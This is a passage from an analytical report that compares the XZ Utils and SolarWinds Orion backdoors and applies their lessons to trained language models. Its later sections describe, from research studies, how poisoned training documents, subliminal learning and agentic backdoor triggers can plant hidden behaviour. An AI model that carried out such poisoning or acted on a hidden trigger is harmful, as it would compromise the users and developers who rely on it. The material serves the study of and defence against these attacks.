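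When Freund started sshd by hand to watch it, as an analyst naturally would, the delay disappeared. The build conditions caused similar confusion, because a library compiled with the usual commands did not contain the backdoor. Freund recalled on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln* (2024) that the backdoor sometimes vanished when he rebuilt the library and came back when he built it again. He attributed part of this to a bug in the backdoor that appeared when the computer ran too many build steps at once.

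Freund met the start-up conditions by clearing every environment variable, restoring only LANG, and starting sshd by its full path. He didn't need to run a server, because the delay appeared even when sshd only printed its help text. On his older machine, that took about 0.5 seconds with the backdoor active and about 0.01 seconds with TERM set, which kept the backdoor inactive. The attackers had meant the TERM condition to frustrate analysis, but it let Freund switch the backdoor on and off and compare the same program in both states.

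### Freund's investigation

Freund works at Microsoft on PostgreSQL, a free database system, and had no role in XZ or OpenSSH. He first encountered the backdoor in late February 2024, when automated PostgreSQL tests began to fail under Valgrind, a tool that monitors how a program uses memory. He investigated but could not decipher the disguised build code in the time he had. He set the tests to ignore Valgrind's warning and hoped that the next version of XZ would fix the problem.

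Others saw the same symptom. Scott (2024) told Fedora on 4 March, in *Invalid writes regression in liblzma.so*, that about 130 of some 1,000 tests in a performance-monitoring project had started failing over the weekend. Richard Jones, a Fedora developer, first ran Valgrind on some of XZ's own tests and found nothing. Later that day he reproduced the error with a one-line program that only loaded liblzma. Valgrind's report pointed to the function _get_cpuid, the backdoor's entry point. Jones rebuilt the package with ifunc turned off, and the errors stopped.

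Jia Tan then supplied an innocent explanation for the Valgrind problem and claimed to fix it in a commit on 8 March. The real fix came the next day, in new versions of the two hidden files. Jia Tan wrote in the commit message that the files had been regenerated with a fixed random seed so that others could reproduce them. Jones marked the Fedora report as fixed by version 5.6.1.

The false explanation was plausible. Cox notes that crashes on Gentoo, which the backdoor didn't affect, seem to have come from a real ifunc bug that Jia Tan also fixed that week. Valgrind also has its own trouble with ifunc, as Mark Wielaard commented under Scott's report after the disclosure. He doubted that he would have found the commit suspicious. Another developer, Eric Blake, pointed out that Jia Tan had used the report as an excuse to enlarge the backdoor.

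In late March, Freund was measuring a new PostgreSQL feature whose effect on speed was very small, so he needed the computer to be almost idle, with no graphical interface running. He had also turned off the processor's turbo mode, which varies its speed. Every so often, sshd used a burst of processor time because strangers' programs on the internet were trying to log in with wrong usernames. Such attempts are ordinary background traffic and should have failed almost at once. On the podcast, Freund said the usual story, which begins with him noticing a slow login, is a myth.

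Freund ran a profiler, which samples a program to find where it spends its time. It attributed much of the time to liblzma but couldn't identify the functions responsible, even though he had installed the files that normally supply their names, as he explained in a comment on the day of the disclosure (andresfreund, 2024, *A backdoor in xz*). He then remembered the Valgrind complaint. He later said that he might not have found the backdoor in March without that earlier oddity in the back of his mind.

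He timed a login only after that. An attempt with a nonexistent username took 0.299 seconds with the old library and 0.807 with the new one. The program on the user's side used 0.202 seconds of processor time in both cases, so the extra half-second came from waiting for the server.

To find out what the server was doing, he used a feature of Intel processors that records each jump a program makes from one piece of code to another. He recorded sshd with the backdoor active and inactive, and looked for where the two records diverged. He then used gdb to stop the program just before that point and follow it from there. This led him to the replaced ifunc choosers, the search through function names and the redirected RSA_public_decrypt.

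He also saw the build produce the same compiled file more than once with different contents, and the new copy was around 50 kilobytes larger. Code from the XZ repository didn't reproduce the problem. This seemed to confirm his suspicion of Debian's package, until he found the same altered build script in XZ's own archives.

Freund warned Debian and a private list of distribution security teams on 28 March, and posted his findings publicly the next morning. He wrote that he was not a security researcher and had not worked out exactly what the injected code checked for. Publishing then was sensible, because administrators only needed to know which versions to remove. Other people had helped improve the message, and Freund apologised later that day for not making their part clearer.

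### A half-second the attackers could have avoided

The backdoor took half a second to find the addresses of the functions it needed, and it repeated the search whenever anyone tried to log in, because sshd starts a fresh copy of itself for each connection. The search didn't need to take that long. With the backdoor inactive, sshd could start, have the dynamic linker look up all its functions, print its help text and exit in about 0.01 seconds. Some of the backdoor's extra work may have disguised what it was looking for, but the slowness itself didn't help hide anything, and a more efficient search would have removed the symptom that restarted Freund's investigation.

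Freund, like Beaumont, thought that the coming change to systemd had rushed the attackers. He suggested on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast that they might otherwise not have released the backdoor while it was still slow. The memory errors also came from poor workmanship, because the code was written for a different memory layout from the one it ran in. The attackers fixed those errors quickly after other people reported them, but nobody had yet reported the delay.

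### What turned an oddity into a finding

Freund's investigation depended on a stable baseline, someone who cared about a small departure from it, open access to the code and the compiled library, and tools that could trace an effect to its cause.

Freund could notice the bursts of processor use because his computer was almost idle and sshd should have used hardly any processor time. On most machines, other programs would have hidden the bursts, and Freund said that an open web browser would have been enough. He also had the previous version of the library, so he could compare the slow login time with a normal one.

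Investigating the oddity took time as well as curiosity. Freund had the skill and a warning sign in February, but he silenced the Valgrind error and went back to his own work. In March, the bursts of CPU use were interfering with measurements he needed, and he had a second reason to suspect the same library.

Open access let him follow the problem across projects he didn't work on. He could rebuild liblzma, watch the compiled file change, and compare Debian's copy with XZ's archive and repository. With a closed product, he could still have measured the delay and examined the compiled program, but he would have had no public source to compare it with and might have had to accept the vendor's explanation.

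Freund used tracing tools to get from a slow program to the instructions that made it slow. Fedora's developers had come close to finding the backdoor three weeks earlier. Their tests had passed until the new version arrived, and Jones spent most of a day investigating the failure with the same archive and source code that Freund had. Valgrind identified the function where the errors began. But turning off ifunc made the errors go away, and a trusted maintainer soon offered a plausible reason for them, so nobody at Fedora traced that function back to the file it had come from.

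## The SolarWinds compromise compared

Four years before XZ, investigators came just as close to finding another planted backdoor but did not pursue it. It was in Orion, software that companies and government departments use to monitor and manage their networks. SolarWinds, the Texas company that makes Orion, delivered the backdoor to about 18,000 customers in updates released between March and June 2020, and nobody identified it until December. As far as anyone has established, the attackers had no one like Jia Tan inside the company. They broke into its network and altered Orion while SolarWinds was compiling it.

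### From the break-in to the first infected update

SolarWinds dates the compromise of its development systems to 4 September 2019 (Krebs on Security, 2021). In October, the company sent customers an Orion update containing harmless code that the attackers had added. Kevin Mandia, chief executive of the security firm FireEye, told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that this was a "dry run" to make sure such changes reached the finished product (*Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary*, 2021).

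The US financial markets regulator, the SEC (2023), gave different dates in an October 2023 lawsuit that accused SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, of misleading investors. According to the complaint, the attackers entered the company's network in January 2019, using stolen credentials and a device that SolarWinds didn't manage, and did their trial run in November. The January date may be compatible with SolarWinds' own, because the attackers could have spent months in the corporate network before reaching the development systems. The November date conflicts with the accounts of SolarWinds and Mandia, who both put the trial run in October.

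The complaint contains much of what is publicly known about events inside the company, but it gives only the SEC's side. A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024 (Prager and Sarlitto, *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds*, 2024). The SEC dropped the rest in November 2025 (SEC, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown*, 2025), so no trial tested the complaint's account.

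The attackers' main tool on the build server that compiled Orion was a program that investigators named SUNSPOT, which inserted the backdoor, SUNBURST, into Orion. The copy investigators found has a build date of 20 February 2020, four months after the trial run, so the attackers must have used an earlier version or some other method for the trial.

Investigators know far more about who carried out the SolarWinds compromise than about Jia Tan. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Senate hearing that substantial evidence pointed to Russia's foreign intelligence agency and none pointed anywhere else. He also gave Microsoft's estimate, based on the amount of engineering it had seen, that at least 1,000 engineers had worked on the operation. A May 2022 update to FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) attributed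 the campaign to APT29, a hacking group that Western governments link to the same agency.

### How SUNSPOT altered Orion during the build

*SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, a security firm that SolarWinds brought in, describes how the program of that name worked. It started whenever the build server did, under a name that resembled a standard Windows component. Once a second, it searched the running programs for MsBuild.exe, the Microsoft tool that manages compilation. When it found MsBuild.exe, it read the tool's memory to identify the project being built. If the project was Orion, SUNSPOT replaced one source file, InventoryManager.cs, with a version that included SUNBURST. Checking every second let it make the switch before the compiler read the file. When the build ended, SUNSPOT restored the original and deleted its backup copy.

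The attackers took care not to break the build, because a failure would have sent SolarWinds' developers looking for the cause. Before replacing InventoryManager.cs, SUNSPOT checked that the original file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, matched the version the attackers had prepared for. Any edit by SolarWinds to that file would therefore have stopped the injection until the attackers supplied a new replacement. SUNSPOT also checked the hash of its replacement after decrypting it, in case the decryption had gone wrong.

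They also turned off compiler warnings around the lines they added, so that warnings about those lines would not appear in the build logs. The few lines that started SUNBURST made Orion ignore any resulting errors. CrowdStrike found what was probably a stop signal, which let SUNSPOT finish any replacement in progress before it quit. Killing the program halfway could have left an altered file behind and broken the next build. The XZ attackers took less care to avoid side effects such as memory errors and slow logins.

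SUNBURST was in only three versions of Orion. *Written Testimony of Sudhakar Ramakrishna* (2021) reported that investigators had found no trace of it in versions released after June 2020. Ramakrishna, who became SolarWinds' chief executive in January 2021, didn't say why it stopped appearing. The company didn't know about SUNSPOT at the time, so the attackers probably chose to stop injecting it.

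### What SUNBURST did on customers' networks

SUNBURST arrived inside a genuine Orion component with a valid SolarWinds signature. *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* (Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin, 2020) describes the checks it made before contacting the attackers. The malware compared the current time with the date its own file was last written, and did nothing until a randomly chosen period of 12 to 14 days had passed.

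The program then checked the name of the computer's Windows network. It stopped if there was no such network, or if the name contained "solarwinds", "test" or any of 13 other entries, several of which looked like names of laboratories. Eckels and colleagues at FireEye suspected that these were SolarWinds' internal networks. If so, the company's testers could have run an infected version for months without activating the backdoor.

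SUNBURST also searched for security software. If it found certain analysis programs or drivers, it paused and tried again later. If it found certain security services, it changed a Windows setting so that they wouldn't start after the next reboot. It stored the names it searched for only as hashes, so an analyst could not read them in the code. XZ's start-up checks had a similar purpose, but they were simpler, and Freund could satisfy them by changing a few settings.

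Once all the checks passed, SUNBURST looked up an internet address ending in avsvmcloud.com. The first part of the address encoded the victim's network name. The attackers ran the server that answered these lookups, so they could see who the victim was and choose a reply. One reply made SUNBURST keep waiting, another shut it down permanently, and a third made it contact a second server for commands. It could then run programs, copy files or restart the computer. It disguised its messages as those of the Orion Improvement Program, a legitimate part of the product.

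The trigger was therefore a reply from the attackers' server rather than a keyed trigger like the one in XZ. It depended on control of an internet domain. Mandia (2021) explained in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* that FireEye worked with Microsoft and the domain company GoDaddy to activate the shutdown feature. This disabled SUNBURST but did not remove attackers who had already moved further into a victim's network. Nobody could have shut down the XZ backdoor this way because it contacted no server. Administrators had to replace the library on each computer.

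According to the SEC, the attackers went further with only about 100 of the nearly 18,000 customers they could reach. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Guts SEC Case Against SolarWinds Over Cyber Practices* reports dozens of companies and at least nine government agencies. At FireEye, the attackers stole credentials that let them log in as employees, then searched email and documents and took tools the firm used to test its clients' defences. Being selective helped the attackers stay hidden, because SUNBURST never received a command on most networks.

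### The warning in May 2020

The US Justice Department noticed SUNBURST more than six months before FireEye did. According to WIRED's 2023 reporting, quoted in Schneier on Security's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier*, the department saw unusual traffic in late May 2020 from a server running a trial version of Orion to an unfamiliar system on the internet. It asked Mandiant, an incident-response company owned by FireEye, to find out whether someone had hacked the server. It also brought in Microsoft, but none of them realised how serious the problem was. Before WIRED's report, the department had said that it learned of the hack on 24 December, according to Techzine's *Department of Justice already knew of SolarWinds hack in May 2020*.

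The SEC's complaint almost certainly describes the same incident from SolarWinds' side. An unnamed government agency told the company in June that Orion had been trying to contact unknown websites since its installation in May. The complaint adds that the agency was still deciding whether to buy Orion, which fits a department using a trial version. An engineer wrote to Brown that Orion's behaviour had "spooked" him. Brown considered two explanations, that an attacker was already on the customer's system or that somebody was studying Orion to use it in larger attacks.

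SolarWinds investigated the traffic but didn't find the cause. Its engineers could have read every line of Orion's source code without finding SUNBURST, because SUNSPOT restored the original file after each build. They would have had to examine the finished program that customers were running, or inspect the build server during a build. They did find many vulnerabilities in Orion, some years old, and employees complained that there weren't enough staff to fix them. With so many known vulnerabilities, they could easily have assumed that one of them explained the traffic.

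In October, a cybersecurity company that used Orion reported similar activity. According to the complaint, SolarWinds' security staff recognised the resemblance because the same part of Orion had downloaded malicious files in both cases. The customer asked on a call whether SolarWinds had seen this before. An employee said no, then messaged a colleague, "Well I just lied." If that account is right, SolarWinds had two independent reports pointing to its own product and kept each customer from learning about the other.

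Freund's investigation had depended on a stable baseline, a person who cared, access to the code and good tracing tools. In 2020 these were split between organisations. The Justice Department saw Orion behaving strangely on its server but didn't have the source code. SolarWinds had the code and the build server, but to its engineers the traffic was an incident on someone else's network.

### How FireEye found the cause

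FireEye began with a different clue, an alert in late November 2020 that someone had registered a second phone to receive login codes for an employee's account. This happens often when popular new phones come out, but FireEye checked with the employee and discovered that an intruder had registered this one.

More than 100 people worked on FireEye's investigation. On 8 December, the company announced that a sophisticated attacker had stolen some of its tools, but it still didn't know how the attacker had got in. The earliest sign of the intrusion was on a server running Orion. After following almost every other lead, the investigators converted Orion's compiled files back into a form that specialists could read. Mandia told the Senate hearing that the Orion update contained 18,000 files, 3,500 of them executable, and that his staff had to deal with over a million lines of low-level code. They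 found SUNBURST, told SolarWinds on 12 December and published their findings the next day.

Mandia called Orion "the last place you'd look". This helps explain how Mandiant could have examined a server with suspicious Orion traffic in the summer without finding the backdoor. Taking apart a trusted vendor's product takes a great deal of work, and few investigators would do it before ruling out stolen passwords and ordinary malware. In December, FireEye had itself been robbed and had ruled out nearly everything else.

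The phone alert also came from a later stage of the attack than Freund's half-second delay. The delay was a side effect of the backdoor's code and appeared on computers nobody had attacked. FireEye's alert came from what the intruders did after SUNBURST let them in. If they had left FireEye alone, as they did with most of Orion's customers, FireEye would have had no second phone to notice.

### The two cases side by side

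| | XZ Utils | SolarWinds Orion |
|---|---|---|
| Point of entry | A maintainer's role, earned through more than two years of contributions | A break-in to the company's network, then to its build server |
| People deceived | Lasse Collin and the distributions that packaged XZ | SolarWinds' developers and the customers who trusted its signed updates |
| Where the malicious code was visible | Disguised in two sample files in the public repository; the script that unpacked them was only in the release archive | In the source folder while a build was running; afterwards, only in the compiled product |
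| Activation | A message made with the attackers' private key, sent during a login attempt | A reply from the attackers' server, after a wait of 12 to 14 days and several checks |
| Time in use | About five weeks from release to disclosure, with no known use by the attackers | Nearly nine months from the first infected update to disclosure |
| How it came to light | An engineer traced unexplained processor use and a slow login | A security firm investigated a theft from its own network |
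| Harm | No known victims | Further intrusions at about 100 organisations, including at least nine US government agencies |

Freund discovered the XZ backdoor before the affected versions had reached most stable Linux systems, whereas Orion's customers received SUNBURST directly in an official update. The difference in harm therefore doesn't show that open-source software is safer, though open access did shorten the XZ investigation once it began.

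### Which controls would have caught which attack

Signature checks would have passed in both cases. SolarWinds signed Orion after compiling it, so the signature also covered SUNBURST. Jia Tan personally signed the XZ archives. In his testimony, Ramakrishna said that code signing had "proven to be inadequate".

Reviewing the source code would have missed SUNBURST, because it was never in the repository. In the XZ repository, a reviewer would have seen two files of unreadable data with plausible labels. Both groups of attackers kept the most readable part of their work out of the repository, where developers normally read code. This suggests that they took the risk of review seriously.

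An organisation could also test an update before installing it widely. A week of laboratory testing would have revealed nothing, because SUNBURST would still have been dormant. Three weeks on a realistic network with internet access might have exposed its lookups, provided that the network's name didn't contain "test" and none of the analysis tools on SUNBURST's list was running. A tester could have shortened the delay by changing the file's date, but would have needed a reason to try this. The XZ backdoor had no delay of days, but its payload would have stayed inactive in any test because only the attackers could produce the message that triggered it.

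Restricting network connections would have been more effective against SUNBURST than against the XZ backdoor. Ramakrishna pointed out that SUNBURST worked only if Orion could reach the internet, which Orion didn't need to do to run. A firewall rule blocking those connections would have made the backdoor useless even if nobody found it. The same rule would have done little against XZ, because its attackers would have connected to the login server from outside. Administrators could have limited who could connect to that server, but many servers have to accept logins from the internet.

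#### Rebuilding from source

SolarWinds could have found SUNBURST by compiling Orion again from the same source code on a separate machine without SUNSPOT. The second copy would have been clean, and comparing it with the release would have revealed the extra code. Ramakrishna's plans after the attack also included this kind of comparison, using several independent build systems that should produce identical results and checking that each compiled release matches its source code.

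The second machine would have to be independent of the first, because if the attackers had installed SUNSPOT on both, the two copies would have contained the same backdoor and matched. The builds would also have to be reproducible, or SUNBURST would be one difference among many harmless ones, such as dates that the compiler records. Even without reproducible builds, a determined engineer could have found SUNBURST by converting the infected component back into source code and comparing it with the real source, because SUNBURST was a whole added section of the program. CrowdStrike did the conversion with a standard tool, and the result closely resembled what the attackers had inserted. But only SolarWinds could have made the comparison, because Orion's customers didn't have the source code.

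For XZ, the result of a rebuild depends on whether it starts from the release archive or the repository. A distribution that recompiled the release archive on a clean machine, under its usual packaging conditions, would have reproduced the backdoor. Two distributions could have done this independently and taken their matching results as evidence that the library was safe. A rebuild from the repository would have produced a clean library, and Malka exposed the backdoor by comparing the two builds.

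#### Comparing the archive with the repository

A direct comparison of XZ's archive with its repository would have listed the altered build script, but only as one of dozens of extra files.

Orion had no public repository or source archive to compare. The equivalent check would have been to verify the source files as the compiler read them. Checking them before or after the build would have found nothing wrong, because SUNSPOT changed InventoryManager.cs only during the build.

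XZ's two sample files were the same in the archive and the repository, so comparing the archive with the repository would not have revealed what the files were for. Only the altered script connected them to the compiled library, and anyone who found it would still have had to follow its instructions to learn what the files contained.

All these comparisons also assume that the reference copy is clean. If the SolarWinds intruders had added SUNBURST to Orion's permanent source code, independent rebuilds would have reproduced it. Someone would have had to read the code and work out what it did to find the backdoor.

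## What corresponds to source code, build and maintainer in a trained model

Investigators exposed both backdoors by recovering the malicious code and reading it. A trained model also has inputs, a process that turns them into a product, and people who control both. Applying the same remedies to a model assumes that these parts match their software counterparts. The table sets out six such matches and what would follow if each were exact.

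| In software | In a trained model | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Training data, and the code that runs the training | Someone who read it could tell how the product will behave |
| The build | The training run | The same inputs would give the same product |
| The release archive | The published weights | Recipients could compare them with the source |
| The sample files that hid the XZ backdoor | Harmless-looking documents in the training data | Something else would have to unpack them, and would leave a trail |
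| A malicious commit | A poisoned example | Developers could remove it and rebuild |
| Maintainers | People who assemble datasets or fine-tune models | An attacker would need their trust or their passwords |

### Reading the training data

The training code is ordinary software, and developers can review it as such. The data is harder to review, mainly because there is so much of it. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models with up to 13 billion parameters (adjustable values, mostly weights), the largest on 260 billion tokens. If four tokens make about three words, a person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need almost 1,500 years to read them all. Leading commercial models are much larger.

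Developers may also train on data that the dataset's curator never saw. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied ten image datasets that consist of lists of web addresses. Each developer downloads the pictures later, and by then some of the domains have expired. Anyone can buy an expired domain and put different pictures at the same addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60, and between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images for $1,000, depending on the dataset. XZ had a similar weakness, because developers could read the repository but distributions built from the archive.

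The second attack used Wikipedia, which publishes regular snapshots of its text. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot program goes through the articles in a documented order, so an attacker can predict when it will reach a given page and edit the page just before. Anyone who trains on that snapshot then gets the attacker's text, even if volunteers remove it from the live page minutes later.

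These findings are now mostly out of date. Carlini and colleagues checked the domains in 2022, and knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset when they wrote. They recommended that curators publish a hash of every item so that developers could detect substitutions, and six of the ten datasets did so. However, a hash check also rejects a picture that a website has merely resized or recompressed.

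In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) describe a broader route through comment sections and other pages where the public can post. Much of what people post online never reaches a model, so they also developed a way to estimate whether planted text survives when developers collect pages and clean the data. They conclude that the route is feasible. Hashes don't protect against this, because the planted text is already on the page when the curator first collects it.

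### How few documents are enough

Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents is enough to poison a model, whatever the size of its training dataset. Researchers had previously expressed the attacker's task as a percentage of the training data. That implied larger models would be harder to poison, since 0.1% of a larger dataset is more documents.

The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models in all. The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured this by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted a rise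 of 50 as a success.

With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The attack worked on the 13-billion-parameter model even though that model had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poison made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

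The well-known figure of 250 documents applies to producing gibberish, a behaviour that takes little learning. Souly and colleagues tested these models straight after pre-training, before the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. They said they didn't know whether such backdoors would survive that training.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took up that question with a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pre-trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text that included poisoned documents. They then trained each model further in three stages, on clean data, to make it an agent, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands on a computer. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's website, so the attacker could change the script at any time without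 changing the model again.

Po
isoned data made up 0.1% of the tokens in the main experiment. Hu and colleagues ran the agent 32 times on each test prompt and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the malicious command at least once. The attack on the largest agent succeeded on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of symbols planted in the task. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. They also did as well as clean models on standard tests. After pre-training, the largest poisoned model averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for a clean model of the same size.

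However, 0.1% of that dataset was about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run with the weaker of the two triggers. That rate could still be useful to an attacker who reaches thousands of users, but it falls far short of reliable control with 250 documents. The number of documents an attacker needs evidently depends on the behaviour, the trigger and the training that follows.

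Larger models were more vulnerable in this experiment. With the file-path trigger, the success rate rose from 13.1% for the smallest agent to 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. All three were trained on the same amount of text, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the larger models had also received more clean data, as they normally would. Souly and colleagues varied model size and clean data together, but only for a backdoor that makes the model output gibberish. These two studies therefore don't show how many documents it would take to plant a useful backdoor in a leading commercial model.

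### Poison that reads like an ordinary document

Unlike the XZ sample files, which were compressed data that no reviewer could read, Hu and colleagues' most effective documents were readable and looked like everyday technical writing. In one, a message describing a routine repair mentioned the malicious command in passing as an installation step. The researchers also tried a more obvious kind of poison, made-up conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. With the file-path trigger, the success rate was 3.2% for the conversations and 92.7% for the ordinary-looking documents. A filter for suspicious conversations would therefore have caught only the weaker attack.

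A poisoned training document is also harder to trace than the sample files. Those files needed an altered build script, which gave investigators evidence to follow. The training run learns from a poisoned document in the same way as from any other, so the attack requires no change to the training code that investigators could find.

A careful reader who came across one of these documents might still have questioned the command, but in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first described in 2025, the training data contains nothing to question. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They instructed a model, the "teacher", to love a certain animal and then had it continue sequences of numbers. A filter discarded any reply that was not a correctly formatted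 list. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the "student", on 10,000 of the remaining replies. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the one the teacher had been told to love, although it had been fine-tuned only on numbers.

When the teacher's instructions favoured Donald Trump, the student of one model named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on numbers from an uninstructed teacher. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of number sequence apart, but it did little better than guessing, scoring 0.53 where chance is 0.5. Cloud and colleagues had also transmitted a tendency towards harmful behaviour this way, and had used computer code and written reasoning as well as numbers.

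Prose can also pass a preference to a model trained on it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) describes student models trained on faithful paraphrases of other texts. Their preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the texts were unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when the texts contradicted the preference. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that a trait was still present in the tenth generation of a chain of models, each trained on filtered output from the one before.

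There is good reason to doubt that subliminal learning is a practical weapon. It generally requires the teacher and student to start from the same model. Van der Weijden and colleagues tested three models. One, Ministral 8B, was almost unaffected, and some students of another became less likely to name the teacher's animal. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trace the effect to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute because it trains a small addition to the original weights without changing them. The effect disappeared when they retrained all the weights instead.

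The transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. In one of their tests, a student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. The original model's rate was 8.9%. Nief and colleagues could not check Cloud and colleagues' results on OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a possible defence, a method that identifies and blocks the transfer without making the student worse at its task.

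Subliminal learning therefore shows that data can be unsafe even if a reader can find nothing wrong with it, although it has not been shown that an attacker could use subliminal learning against a major developer. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) also showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### The training run as a build

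A compiler translates written instructions, so each time SolarWinds compiled the altered InventoryManager.cs, the result contained SUNBURST, whatever was in Orion's other files. The effect of a poisoned training example, by contrast, can depend on the rest of the training data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a hidden backdoor once a developer adds clean data, so auditing a dataset in isolation can be misleading.

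The result of training also depends partly on chance, because a run usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. Hu and colleagues trained their largest agent three times with the same recipe and the rare-string trigger. The attack succeeded on 10.5% of prompts on average, but on 20.0% in one run. Two developers who trained on identical data would normally get different weights, so they could not compare their results bit for bit the way Malka did with XZ.

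Thorough records can reduce this problem. The developers of Pythia, a family of open models, published their code, intermediate versions of the weights and the internal state of the training program. This let Souly and colleagues resume a run halfway through and reproduce the original procedure. An outsider with such records could check that a developer trained a model as described. But repeating the training on poisoned data would produce another poisoned model, just as recompiling the XZ archive would have reproduced the backdoor.

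Published weights are more like Orion's compiled files than XZ's release archive, which contained source code. FireEye could turn Orion's files back into readable code, but weights have no readable form to recover. Even a developer with the full dataset cannot match its documents to particular weights.

### Taking a planted behaviour out again

Once people knew about the XZ backdoor, removing it was easy. Distributions went back to an older version, and Collin reversed the eight malicious commits, each of which listed exactly what Jia Tan had changed.

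If a developer finds poisoned documents in a dataset after training a model on it, deleting them does not change the model. The developer could go back to weights saved earlier in the run, but this helps only if the poisoned documents came late. Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both scattered theirs throughout pre-training, so their training runs had no long clean stretch to go back to.

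Training the model further on clean data takes less compute than starting again, and it sometimes works. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. They could not explain why. Hu and colleagues saw almost no decline with the file-path trigger. The backdoor's success rate in their largest agent was 92.0% after the first stage of clean training, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third.

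The difference may come from how deeply a model has learned the behaviour. Hu and colleagues suggest that their documents taught the model a supposed fact about what to do in a certain situation, and that later training on tool use did not require the model to unlearn it. They did not test this explanation directly.

Retraining from scratch without the poison is the surest remedy, but it costs about as much as the first run, and the developer has to find nearly all the poison beforehand. If an attacker planted 500 documents for the gibberish backdoor and the developer removed half of them, the remaining 250 would be enough to create the backdoor again. Anyone who had fine-tuned the first model would also have to repeat that work on the new one.

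### Who holds the maintainer's position

Many people and companies can alter a model between the first training run and its use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists the original developer, companies that fine-tune the model, people who merge several models into one or compress a model to run on smaller computers, and the services that distribute it. Users trust them much as distributions trusted Jia Tan, and an attacker could earn such a position just as patiently.

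Workers who write examples for fine-tuning may be the closest match. Developers often buy these examples from contractors, and Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could get a job with one. The attacker would then know what the data was for and could place malicious examples in a small dataset used late in training. Researchers have not closely studied how feasible this would be in practice.

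Jia Tan's long effort to win Collin's trust left a public record that researchers could study. Someone who poisons web pages used as training data doesn't need anyone's trust, and a comment on a public page may leave only a username and a date. The attacker never has to deal with the model's developer, so there is nobody in Collin's position who might become suspicious.

This attacker gives up much of the control that Jia Tan had. Jia Tan could test the backdoor, choose its release date and fix it when it caused errors. Someone who posts text on web pages doesn't know whether it will get through a developer's filters, how the developer will train the model, or which model will learn from it. Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew only that the documents would enter the dataset. Graf and colleagues set out to estimate whether they would.

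### What signatures and training records prove

*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) describes two newer tools that software developers can use to record where a product came from. SLSA is a standard for recording who or what built a file, the instructions and settings used, and the components it was built from, each identified by its hash. Sigstore lets developers sign files with short-lived keys tied to an existing online account, and enters each signature in a public log.

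Sigstore would not have stopped the XZ backdoor, because Jia Tan was a legitimate maintainer and the public log would have recorded a genuine signature. A build record might have been more useful if distributions had accepted only archives that an independent service had made from the repository. Jia Tan would then have had to put the altered build script in the repository, where other people could see it. But the test files that hid the malicious code were already there, and nobody had objected to them.

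The same kinds of record can exist for a model. A signature on the weights shows which company published them. A training record can list the datasets, code and settings, with hashes to show that nobody has changed them since. But suppose an honest company trains a model on web text containing 250 poisoned documents, signs the weights and publishes a complete record. The model has a backdoor, even though every statement in the record is true. The hashes still match because the documents were already poisoned when the company collected them.

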